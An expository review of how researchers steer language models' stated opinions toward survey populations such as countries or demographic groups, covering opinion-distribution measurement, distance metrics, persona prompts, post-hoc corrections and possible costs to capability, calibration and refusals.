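# Steering a language model's stated values toward a target population, and what it costs in capability, calibration and refusals

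## What steering a model toward a population means

Steering a language model toward a population means changing the model or its instructions so that its answers to opinion questions resemble a chosen group's survey answers. That group, the target population, may be a country, a party, an age bracket or a religious community. Steering changes the model's stated values, which are the opinions and priorities it expresses when asked. These are distinct from how the model acts when it carries out a task.

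The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked Americans how high a priority the federal government should give to education spending, for the sake of future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". A well-steered model reproduces these four shares, whereas a model that always picks the most common answer misses almost half the public. Any unwanted change that comes with steering, such as worse arithmetic or a new reluctance to answer harmless questions, is a collateral loss.

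### From the next token to an opinion distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("umbrella" might be "um" plus "brella"). For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. It gives a token with score z the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax flattens the distribution if the temperature is above one and sharpens it if the temperature is below one.

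Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this approach to put survey questions to models, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) already treats their method as standard. The researcher writes out the question with lettered options, ends the prompt where the answer letter should come, and reads off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The researcher then ignores all other tokens and rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the letters get 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, with the other half of the probability on unrelated tokens. Dividing by 0.50 gives 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. These percentages are the model's opinion distribution on the question, which can be compared with Pew's shares using a distance measure.

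This method has to account for refusals and missing option letters. Many surveys record "Refused" as an answer; Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the distribution and computed the model's refusal probability separately. Commercial interfaces return only the most probable tokens, sometimes as few as five, so an option letter can be missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the top 20 tokens, divides leftover probability among the missing options up to a cap, and assigns equal shares when no usable option letter appears. An evenly divided public would also produce equal shares, so a model that failed to answer could be mistaken for one that had captured disagreement.

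A researcher can also get a distribution from a model by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to write down percentages for the group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating these readings as interchangeable, and they can differ widely. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, prompted three models to predict the answers of particular groups to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the option with the highest letter probability. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, averaged 0.766 for the human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities. So a model can describe a group's disagreements fairly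 well and still give one answer every time under greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues call the written percentages the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities its behaviour.

### Base models, post-training and adapters

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

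Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores serve as rewards for training the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a third technique, in which developers reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

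Post-training changes the opinions a model expresses before any steering. Among the OpenAI and AI21 Labs models of the time, Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback shifted opinions toward those of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One such model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Post-training also affects which way of measuring a model's opinions is most informative. In *SimBench*, a benchmark of how well models simulate human answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities base models assigned to answer letters, but asked post-trained models for percentages because their letter probabilities matched people markedly worse.

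An adapter is a way to train a model further with little compute and without overwriting it. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common kind. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W. The adapted model then uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 pair of B and A holds 65,536. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly, and adding a different product switches to another adapter, so the same model can use one adapter for Estonia and another for retired Texans. While an adapter is on, it can affect every answer, including those that have nothing to do with opinions.

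### Who wants this, and why

Survey researchers have the most obvious use for a model that answers like a population. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes uses that vary widely in risk. It is fairly safe to run a questionnaire through a model repeatedly before sending it to people, to find ambiguous wording or questions that lead to the wrong follow-up. Filling in answers for groups the human sample barely reached is riskier, since the model may extrapolate in ways nobody can inspect. Some vendors now go further and market "samples" with no human respondents. The task force suspects that models are least accurate at imitating the populations that are most expensive to reach, which would weaken the economic case for using models where the potential savings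 are largest.

Pew Research Center does not use models to report what the public thinks. In its *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods and innovation, gives a reason of principle, that polling exists to ask people, and cites studies that found AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Other researchers treat such faults as a training problem. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset of 70,000 pairs, each matching a subpopulation with its distribution of answers, for training models to predict those distributions.

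Developers, by contrast, take up steering because governments and communities want assistants that fit them. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula, and states that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published the same day, reports on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped for a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A government's line is one position, while a survey of residents would give a distribution of opinions, which might not favor that position. "Reflecting a country's values" can mean matching either one, and the two require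 different training data and tests.

Researchers who study bias steer models to learn how the unsteered model behaves. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, assigned models 11 identities, including a chief financial officer, an advocate for an environmental group and five attitude types drawn from a real survey. It compared the answers with those the models gave with no role and with the usual "helpful assistant" role. It also replaced "You are" with "I am" to test whether a model drifts toward the views of a user who merely mentions who they are.

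### Simulation on request and changed defaults

Steering a model toward a population can mean having it simulate that population on request or changing its default answers. A pollster who asks a model to answer as rural Canadians would is running a simulation, and the next user, who makes no such request, should get the model's ordinary answers. A developer who retrains the model to express rural Canadian opinions to anyone who asks has changed its defaults. Santurkar and colleagues measured default opinions and simulation separately. To measure what they called representativeness, they asked each question with no context and compared the model's answers with the public's. To measure steerability, they put a description of a group before the question, such as an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat, and checked whether the answers moved toward that group's.

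OpenAI's policy for its models also depends on the distinction. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says the models should default to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Such a model could simulate Democrats, Republicans and Estonians very well without resembling any of them by default.

The same technique can be used to simulate a population or to change a model's defaults. A persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of some group, can simulate that group, but a company that hides one at the top of every conversation has changed its product's defaults. Similarly, a researcher can turn on an adapter only when it is needed, while a company can leave it on for every customer.

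How much the side effects of steering matter depends on how the model is used. In a simulation, they matter mainly if they spoil the simulated answers. A model with changed defaults is still used to write code and explain medical leaflets, so any damage also affects people who have no interest in its opinions. The two uses sometimes require opposite results. SimBench includes factual questions on which the target is the share of people who chose each option, including wrong ones. A model that reproduces a common misconception in the right proportion does well as a simulator, but as an assistant it tells some users something false.

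### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the vocabulary that much of this field now uses in *Position*. They object that post-training tends to fit a model to an average human preference and treats disagreement as noise. They define three ways a pluralistic model could preserve that disagreement.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a requested perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the reference population does.

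Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a made-up question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response sets out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, answers according to that priority. A distributional model succeeds if, over many runs, it gives the three positions in the same proportions as residents do, say 50%, 30% and 20%. Any one run may mention only one position, so the model can look one-sided to an individual user.

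Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each version. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poorly drawn window produces false balance. Steering by broad labels risks reducing a group to a stereotype, and developers may not want to offer some perspectives at all, such as hateful ones. Matching a distribution means voicing harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. It also requires a definite population, which is hard to identify for a general assistant with users everywhere.

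Steering toward a survey population usually combines steerable and distributional pluralism. The researcher names a group, then compares the model's distribution of answers with that group's. Research has concentrated on these two kinds. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers that met their criteria by aim and reference population, with some papers counted more than once. They counted 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton.

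### Two meanings of "calibration"

Sorensen and colleagues describe a distributionally pluralistic model as "well-calibrated" to its population, and Jo likewise writes of models "calibrated" on a set of survey-style questions. In the older sense used elsewhere in machine learning, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. This is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better.

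A model can have some of these properties without the others. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment, then tests it on data. A classifier that knew exactly how people vote on every item would output 60% and 40% when people split 60/40 between two labels. The standard test counts the majority label as correct, so on such items the classifier would always be right but only 60% confident, which the test scores as a 40-point error. On a set of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, a classifier that matched the human votes exactly had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Adjusting the trained classifier's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

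A paper that reports improved "calibration" after training on survey data may not show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is safer to reserve "calibration" for factual confidence and to call agreement with a population's answers "distribution match". The two can overlap when experts disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses the example of skin lesions that dermatologists classify differently, and argues that a model's confidence should match the spread of expert judgments in such cases. But most exam questions have one right answer, and a model is underconfident if it spreads its probability across the options the way a divided public would.

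### Where steering might do damage

Researchers have looked for unintended losses from steering in three main areas, one of which is reasoning and factual knowledge. Jo, for example, trained a model on opinion data and then tested it on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. MMLU is an especially relevant test because training on surveys teaches a model to spread probability over the letters A to D, and MMLU uses the same letters for questions with a single right answer.

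Steering could also harm calibration on factual questions, because a habit of hedging learned on questions of opinion could carry over to questions of fact, even where the top answer stays correct. Assistants also learn in post-training to refuse dangerous requests, and further training could weaken that behaviour or make it trigger too easily. Refusing a harmless request is called a false refusal. This is different from the "Refused" box on a questionnaire, which respondents have a right to choose.

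## Choosing a target population and measuring the distance to it

Steering a model toward a population requires data on how that population answers questions. For Americans, the usual source is the American Trends Panel, which the Pew Research Center uses to poll thousands of people at a time on subjects from guns to online dating. Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of these polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions with separate answer distributions for 60 demographic groups. The General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago, covers some of the same topics with different questions and respondents, so it is useful for checking whether a model trained on Pew data has learned Pew's style of question better than the public's opinions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* uses 133 General Social Survey questions for this check.

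Researchers who compare countries mostly use the World Values Survey. Its latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses 144 of its opinion questions. GlobalOpinionQA, another common dataset, combines the World Values Survey with Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. *SocioBench* (2025) draws on the International Social Survey Programme, with 481,629 respondents in more than 30 countries.

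Models have probably seen a famous survey's questions and published results during training. A model could therefore reproduce a country's answers from memory and still fail on a question nobody has asked before. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, included a survey on the 2025 German election because interviewers collected its answers after most of the tested models had come out.

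The measured distance also depends on which questions are included. Liu and colleagues removed questions about a respondent's own experience, which a model doesn't have. Wightman and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models answered, which excluded eight, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. A match score computed this way omits some of the questions on which steering is most likely to be contentious.

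### The top answer, the distribution or the individual

The simplest target is the group's most common answer. It is easy to score, but a model can match it more often while its distribution of answers moves further from the group's. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* includes an example from Modular Pluralism, a method in which one model combines the opinions of several others trained on texts from different communities. The method missed the public's top answer on 55.6% of OpinionQA questions, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting, but its distributions were further from the public's than an equal split across the options would have been.

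Another possible target is each respondent's own answer. The researcher describes one real person at a time, asks the model to predict that person's answer, and adds up the predictions. This is useful for filling in missing answers, but better predictions of individuals don't guarantee a more accurate overall distribution. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models six facts about each of 340 respondents to the General Social Survey, including age, education and party, and asked the models to predict each person's views on vaccines. Rewriting a casual prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa,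 which can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they are no more accurate. In this case the average squared error went up slightly.

The whole distribution of the population's answers is the right target for most steering work. Researchers who also need the model to represent individuals accurately have to test that separately.

### Countries and the groups within them

Many studies treat a country as the population, which assumes that its people are similar enough for one target to represent them. Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University tested how much country matters compared with other factors. They asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek value questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, without assigning them a persona. They compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries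 and Israel.

For each question, a respondent's alignment score is 1 minus the gap between their answer and the model's divided by the number of options. On a five-point question, answers two steps apart score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over questions gives each person one score per model. The largest difference between countries was 0.090, between Sweden at the top and Bulgaria at the bottom. The largest difference on any demographic variable was 0.051, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also scored higher.

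Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores, at least as much as 15 demographic variables combined. The differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to the same demographic mix, so Swedes, for example, probably don't score higher only because more of them are well educated or secular. Country and demographics together explained up to 42.8% of the variation, so each explains some that the other doesn't.

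The importance of country also depended on which questions were used to measure values. The full set covers matters such as trust, climate change and the rights of gay couples. Country explained much less for most of the models on a subset of 21 questions, each of which describes a fictional person and asks "how much is this person like you?" A national target therefore makes more sense for social and political opinions than for abstract personal values.

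These scores have a weakness as a target because a model can score highly by answering at the midpoint of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The two models with the highest average scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that tended to answer at the midpoint. Such answers don't show how people disagree, and measuring that disagreement requires comparing distributions.

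### Three distances and a worked example

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares. It equals the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two sets identical, regardless of how far apart those answers are. This suits questions whose answers have no order, such as which party someone voted for.

Most opinion questions have ordered answers. If the whole public says "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is closer than one that always says "not at all", but the total variation distance is at its maximum of 1 for both. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it moves. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the absolute gaps at each option between the two distributions' running totals, counted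 from the first option. Dividing by one less than the number of options scales the distance to between 0 and 1.

On the earlier Pew question about education spending, the public split 53.8%, 34.0%, 8.2% and 3.9%, from "a top priority" down to "should not be done". Suppose a model gives 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. The running totals after the first three options are 53.8, 87.8 and 96.0 for the public and 80, 95 and 99 for the model. The gaps are 26.2, 7.2 and 3.0 percentage points, which sum to 36.4, or 0.364 of a step. There are three steps from the first option to the last, so the distance is 0.364 / 3, or about 0.12.

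The Jensen-Shannon distance is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q is the sum over options of P × log(P/Q). The KL divergence is infinite if an option has zero probability under Q but not under P. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by averaging P and Q into a mixture and taking the mean of their KL divergences from it. The distance is the square root of that mean and runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the options.

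The table applies all three to the education question, for the model above and for two crude predictions.

| Predicted shares | Wasserstein | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 4%, 1% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100% on "a top priority" | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 25% on each option | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Of the crude predictions, putting all the probability on the top answer beats an even split by Wasserstein distance, because most of the public chose that answer or one next to it, but the even split does better by the other two measures. So a paper's choice of measure can decide which of two methods looks better, and distances from different measures can't be compared directly.

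Papers that use the same measure may report it differently. Liu and colleagues, like Santurkar and colleagues, subtract the Wasserstein distance from 1 and call the result alignment, so higher is better. Huang and Lee report the distance in steps between answer options. Their figure of 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini on a five-point question would be about 0.17 on the scale used here.

### What counts as close

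A distance of 0.12 is hard to interpret without reference points. The usual reference point for a bad result is the human sample's distance from a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share and requires no knowledge of the public. For a good result, it is the distance between the human sample and a resample of itself. The researcher repeatedly draws respondents at random from the original sample and measures how far their answers differ from the full sample's. A model can't be expected to come closer than that, since the survey's own figures would shift by about as much with different respondents.

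On OpinionQA, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* reports a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 for the uniform guess and 0.031 for the human resample. The resample distance is 0.013 for Americans aged 65 and over but 0.043 for those who didn't finish high school, probably because fewer of them took part. The uniform guess is further off when opinion is lopsided, as in the education example, where its distance is 0.29. Because both distances depend on the data, they have to come from the same questions and groups as the result they are compared with.

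The same paper calls the uniform guess an upper bound, but models can do worse, simply by being confident about the wrong answer.

An ordinary statistical model is a more demanding baseline. Huang and Lee fitted an ordered logit, a standard regression for ranked answers, to the same six facts about each respondent that they gave the language models. The regression's predicted distribution of answers on whether vaccines are safe was 0.16 of a step from the real one, while the language models' were between 0.38 and 0.67 away. About a quarter of respondents had neither agreed nor disagreed, an answer the language models almost never predicted. The regression had the advantage of learning from other respondents to the same survey, but a researcher who already has some survey data has it too, and should check whether a language model adds anything.

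Comparisons between countries also need to correct for how close each country is to the global average. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered near the middle whatever the country. They were closest to the real scores for India, but mainly because India's scores are near the global average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country, which gives a higher score when the models match a country that a generic answer would miss. On this ratio the United States scored 1.99, India 1.02 and Bangladesh 0.59.

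### Getting the distribution out of the model

The distance also depends on how the researcher reads the model's answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" as the next token were far from the stated odds. When they asked instead for a string of 30 flips, or for the percentages in words, the results were much closer to those odds.

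The same happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as various groups and measured the total variation distance to those groups' real answers. A uniform guess scored 0.363. GPT-4's letter probabilities scored 0.550, considerably worse than guessing, while a string of 30 sampled answers scored 0.278 and stated percentages scored 0.229. Rescaling the letter probabilities with a temperature lowered their score to 0.273, so overconfidence accounted for much of GPT-4's error. The same correction hardly helped Llama 3 70B. Some early findings that models match people badly may therefore be due in good part to using letter probabilities.

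Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from a model, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys. Having the model state percentages matched the distribution of a group's answers best. Restricting the model's output to one valid option predicted individuals' answers best on most of the surveys. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, supports both methods, as well as letter probabilities and free-text answers that a model later sorts into options.

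Which reading to use depends on what the steered model is for. A pollster can use the percentages the model states and, if they need individual answers, draw them from those percentages with a random number generator. A developer who has changed a model's default opinions needs to sample its answers, because those are what users will see.

### How sensitive the match is to the set-up

A model's answers often depend on the order and labels of the options, though they shouldn't. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gives the example of a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life, with answers listed either from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up. A model that tends to choose the first option will look devout in one version and secular in the other. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and also switched between lettered and written-out answers,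 then measured how well the responses agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the largest models, agreement was only 0.27 with first-token probabilities, against 0.74 when the model had to pick one valid option. For the smallest models, agreement with the second method fell to 0.18, while first-token probabilities gave low agreement at every size. Averaging over several orders is a sensible precaution with any method, and close to essential with first-token probabilities.

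The language of the prompt can also matter. In their study of global opinion, Liu and colleagues found that prompting in the local language improved alignment in more than 82% of cases across all their models, countries and prompts. When they asked GPT-4 for percentages without naming a country, its alignment with the Chinese public was 0.815 in English and 0.853 in Chinese. GPT-5's alignment with Germans didn't improve when they switched to German. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude found no benefit from Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but it used letter probabilities, which may explain the difference. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that the moral judgments of the model they studied varied between languages without preserving the differences between the corresponding countries. Changing the language is easy to try,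 but it doesn't necessarily make a model answer like the people who speak it.

Decoding and step-by-step reasoning interact. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to four small open models, with and without reasoning before the answer, and with greedy or random decoding. The measure was the squared difference between the model's average answer and the country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Mistral 7B and the United States, the results were:

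| | Random sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| Reasoning first | 0.022 | 0.188 |

Reasoning roughly halved the error with sampling and doubled it with greedy decoding. The largest difference between any two countries in the study, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. Depending on these settings, the same model could therefore look about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or much further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

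Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling, but the evidence for reasoning is mixed. In the same experiment, reasoning made another model, EuroLLM, markedly worse even with sampling, and Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit across ten models. The case for taking many samples is stronger. Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable average and several hundred for a stable KL divergence, whereas many earlier studies took between one and ten.

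### How answers hang together

Every distance so far treats each question separately. Suppose half of a population supports policy A, half supports policy B, and nobody supports both. A model that answers each question independently at random, with a 50% chance of yes, matches both distributions exactly, but a quarter of its simulated people support both policies. This doesn't matter if the researcher only wants the level of support for each policy, but it invalidates any analysis of how beliefs are related, such as whether people who worry about climate change also want higher taxes.

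Libovický's self-correlation distance can detect the problem. It builds a table of the correlations between people's answers to each pair of questions, and a second table for the model, treating each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the tables (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The model has to answer all the questions in one conversation, because answers from separate conversations can't be linked.

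The self-correlation distance between pairs of countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Between models and people it ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1, so every model was further from the human populations than any two countries were from each other. Mistral 7B's best set-up on the separate questions had an error of 0.022 and a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Under the same settings, Llama 3 had a larger error, 0.059, but a smaller self-correlation distance, 1.29. Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated with each other than real people's are, as if each simulated person held a more consistent set of beliefs. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the design, because the runs had no personas, and random variation between runs of one model is a poor substitute for differences between people.

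Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for the same fault in steered models. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare persona prompts with adapters trained on Reddit posts by ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. The adapters came closer to human answers on individual questions, while the persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions. Neither method came close to the human pattern of correlations. The study calculated these correlations from each group's average answers, so they show whether a model reproduces, for example, the tendency of groups that prize obedience to be more religious, but not whether it reproduces the same pattern among individuals within a group. Testing that requires complete simulated questionnaires from many members of each group.

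## Steering with prompts and with corrections to the output

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the target population in the prompt. A researcher can also adjust the answer distribution after the model produces it, or combine the answers to several prompts. None of these methods changes the model's weights or internal activations, and many work on commercial models available only through an interface.

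### Persona formats

Santurkar and colleagues wrote their persona prompts in three formats that later studies copied. The question-and-answer format puts an answered background question before the opinion question, for example one asking which part of the United States the respondent lives in, with the answer "South". The biography format uses a first-person statement such as "I currently reside in the South." The third format is an instruction to answer as if the model lived in the South.

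*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* compared these formats on about 500 OpinionQA questions and 22 groups, using letter probabilities. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers. A uniform guess scored 0.178 and a human resample 0.031.

| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
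| Biography | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| "As if you were" | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.209 |

Llama-3-70B came closest with the question-and-answer format, but covered only about a quarter of the distance between a uniform guess and a human resample. With the "as if" format, it did worse than a uniform guess. All four models were base models, so they may not have treated the "as if" prompt as an instruction, though Mistral-7B did slightly better with that prompt than with the biography.

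A model can beat a uniform guess without using the persona. The same paper tested for this by prompting for one group and comparing the answers with another group's. Among real Americans, two groups' answers differ more when their levels of education are further apart. Llama-2-7B's answers didn't show this pattern, so naming a group hadn't steered the model toward it. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 with the question-and-answer format because it put most of its probability on a single letter.

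Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine persona prompts on five post-trained models, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying race and gender. The prompts assigned the role by addressing the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asking it to think of such a person, or presenting an interview in which the person has already answered questions about themselves. They conveyed race and gender through ordinary descriptions, labelled categories, or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". The study covered 15 combinations of race and gender in writing tasks but only eight on survey questions, because OpinionQA has no data on nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents.

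The interview format matched the survey answers best. The improvement was statistically significant in four of the five models, but it was small. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the average distance was 0.12 in interviews that stated race and gender outright and 0.14 with every other prompt. The choice of model mattered far more. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did no better than random answers, whose average distance was 0.25. Llama gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It was often right about a group's most common answer, but its probabilities showed almost none of the disagreement within the group.

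Asking for percentages avoids much of this overconfidence, but adding a persona still improves the match only slightly. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked models for a distribution of answers with and without an instruction to imagine being a member of the target group, in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. The instruction raised the average score across five models and three surveys from 80.1% to 81.1% on Santurkar and colleagues' alignment measure, where 100% is a perfect match.

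### Examples and the population's language

In few-shot prompting, a researcher shows the model a group's real answer distributions on a few survey questions, then asks for the group's distribution on a new one. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* used the five Pew questions most similar to each test question as examples. All four base models scored between 0.166 and 0.186, worse than with the question-and-answer persona alone. But the models had to write out percentages in a fixed format, which may have hurt their scores more than the examples did.

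Liu and colleagues had more success with post-trained models on the World Values Survey. They combined personas and examples with prompts in the local language. The table gives the average alignment of eight models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
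| Persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and five examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Writing the prompt in the local language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more than either alone. Since the language made a difference even when the prompt named the country, it probably does more than identify the country. The examples improved the match with Germany only when the prompt was in German.

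Liu and colleagues chose countries where the survey used a single language, so the results don't show which language would work best for a country like Singapore, where different respondents answer in different languages.

### Learning a correction from survey answers

Kambhatla and colleagues also tried correcting the model's answers afterwards, on the theory that a model's distribution may lean the right way but be too extreme. They fitted a regression that predicts the share of people who chose an option from the probability the model gives it. In their example, about trust in doctors and nurses, the model gives the four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while the shares of people who chose them are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each option supplies one training pair, so the first pair is 0.6 and 0.25. On a new question, the regression converts each of the model's probabilities into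 a predicted share, and the researcher rescales the shares to sum to 1.

Suppose the regression maps 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2 to 0.25 and 0 to 0.1. The corrected distribution is then 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, and its scaled Wasserstein distance from the public's falls from 0.18 to 0.10. But the two middle options still have equal shares, although five times as many people chose one as the other. The regression's only input is a probability, without the option it belongs to, so it can correct overconfidence without adding information about the public that the model's answer lacks.

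Across 15 models, the correction improved alignment in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and prompting method, with an average change of 16.3 percentage points. Weak models gained the most. On the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health, OLMo-2-7B's alignment rose from 59.8% to 85.1%, while Claude 3.5's fell from 89.3% to 87.7%. On OpinionQA, Claude 3.5 stayed at 91.7%. One to ten complete human distributions were usually enough to train the regression. The gains were more consistent than those from few-shot prompting.

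Some of this improvement may arise only because a uniform guess scores better than an overconfident model. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that named no group, nine of the 15 corrected scores in the main results, from four different models, were exactly 80.3%. That would happen if the regression returned the same number for every probability, which gives each option an equal share after rescaling. The model's answers would then have no effect on the result. Anyone who uses this method should compare the corrected distributions with a uniform guess.

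Using one regression for all groups also improves alignment with some groups but reduces it with others. Averaged over five models, alignment with Southern Africa rose from 74.4% to 85.9%, but alignment with Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6% to 82.6%. Kambhatla and colleagues expect a separate regression for each group to do better, though this would require survey data from every group.

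### Averaging simulated subgroups

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a country's distribution of answers to a question when no survey data exist. The method combines the answers of simulated subgroups. For each question, a model selects any relevant characteristics from education, religion and ethnicity to use alongside age and gender. The software then lists every combination of these characteristics and estimates each one's share of the population by multiplying published figures. If 20% of a country is over 65 and 10% is Buddhist, it estimates that 2% are Buddhists over 65, which assumes that age and religion are unrelated.

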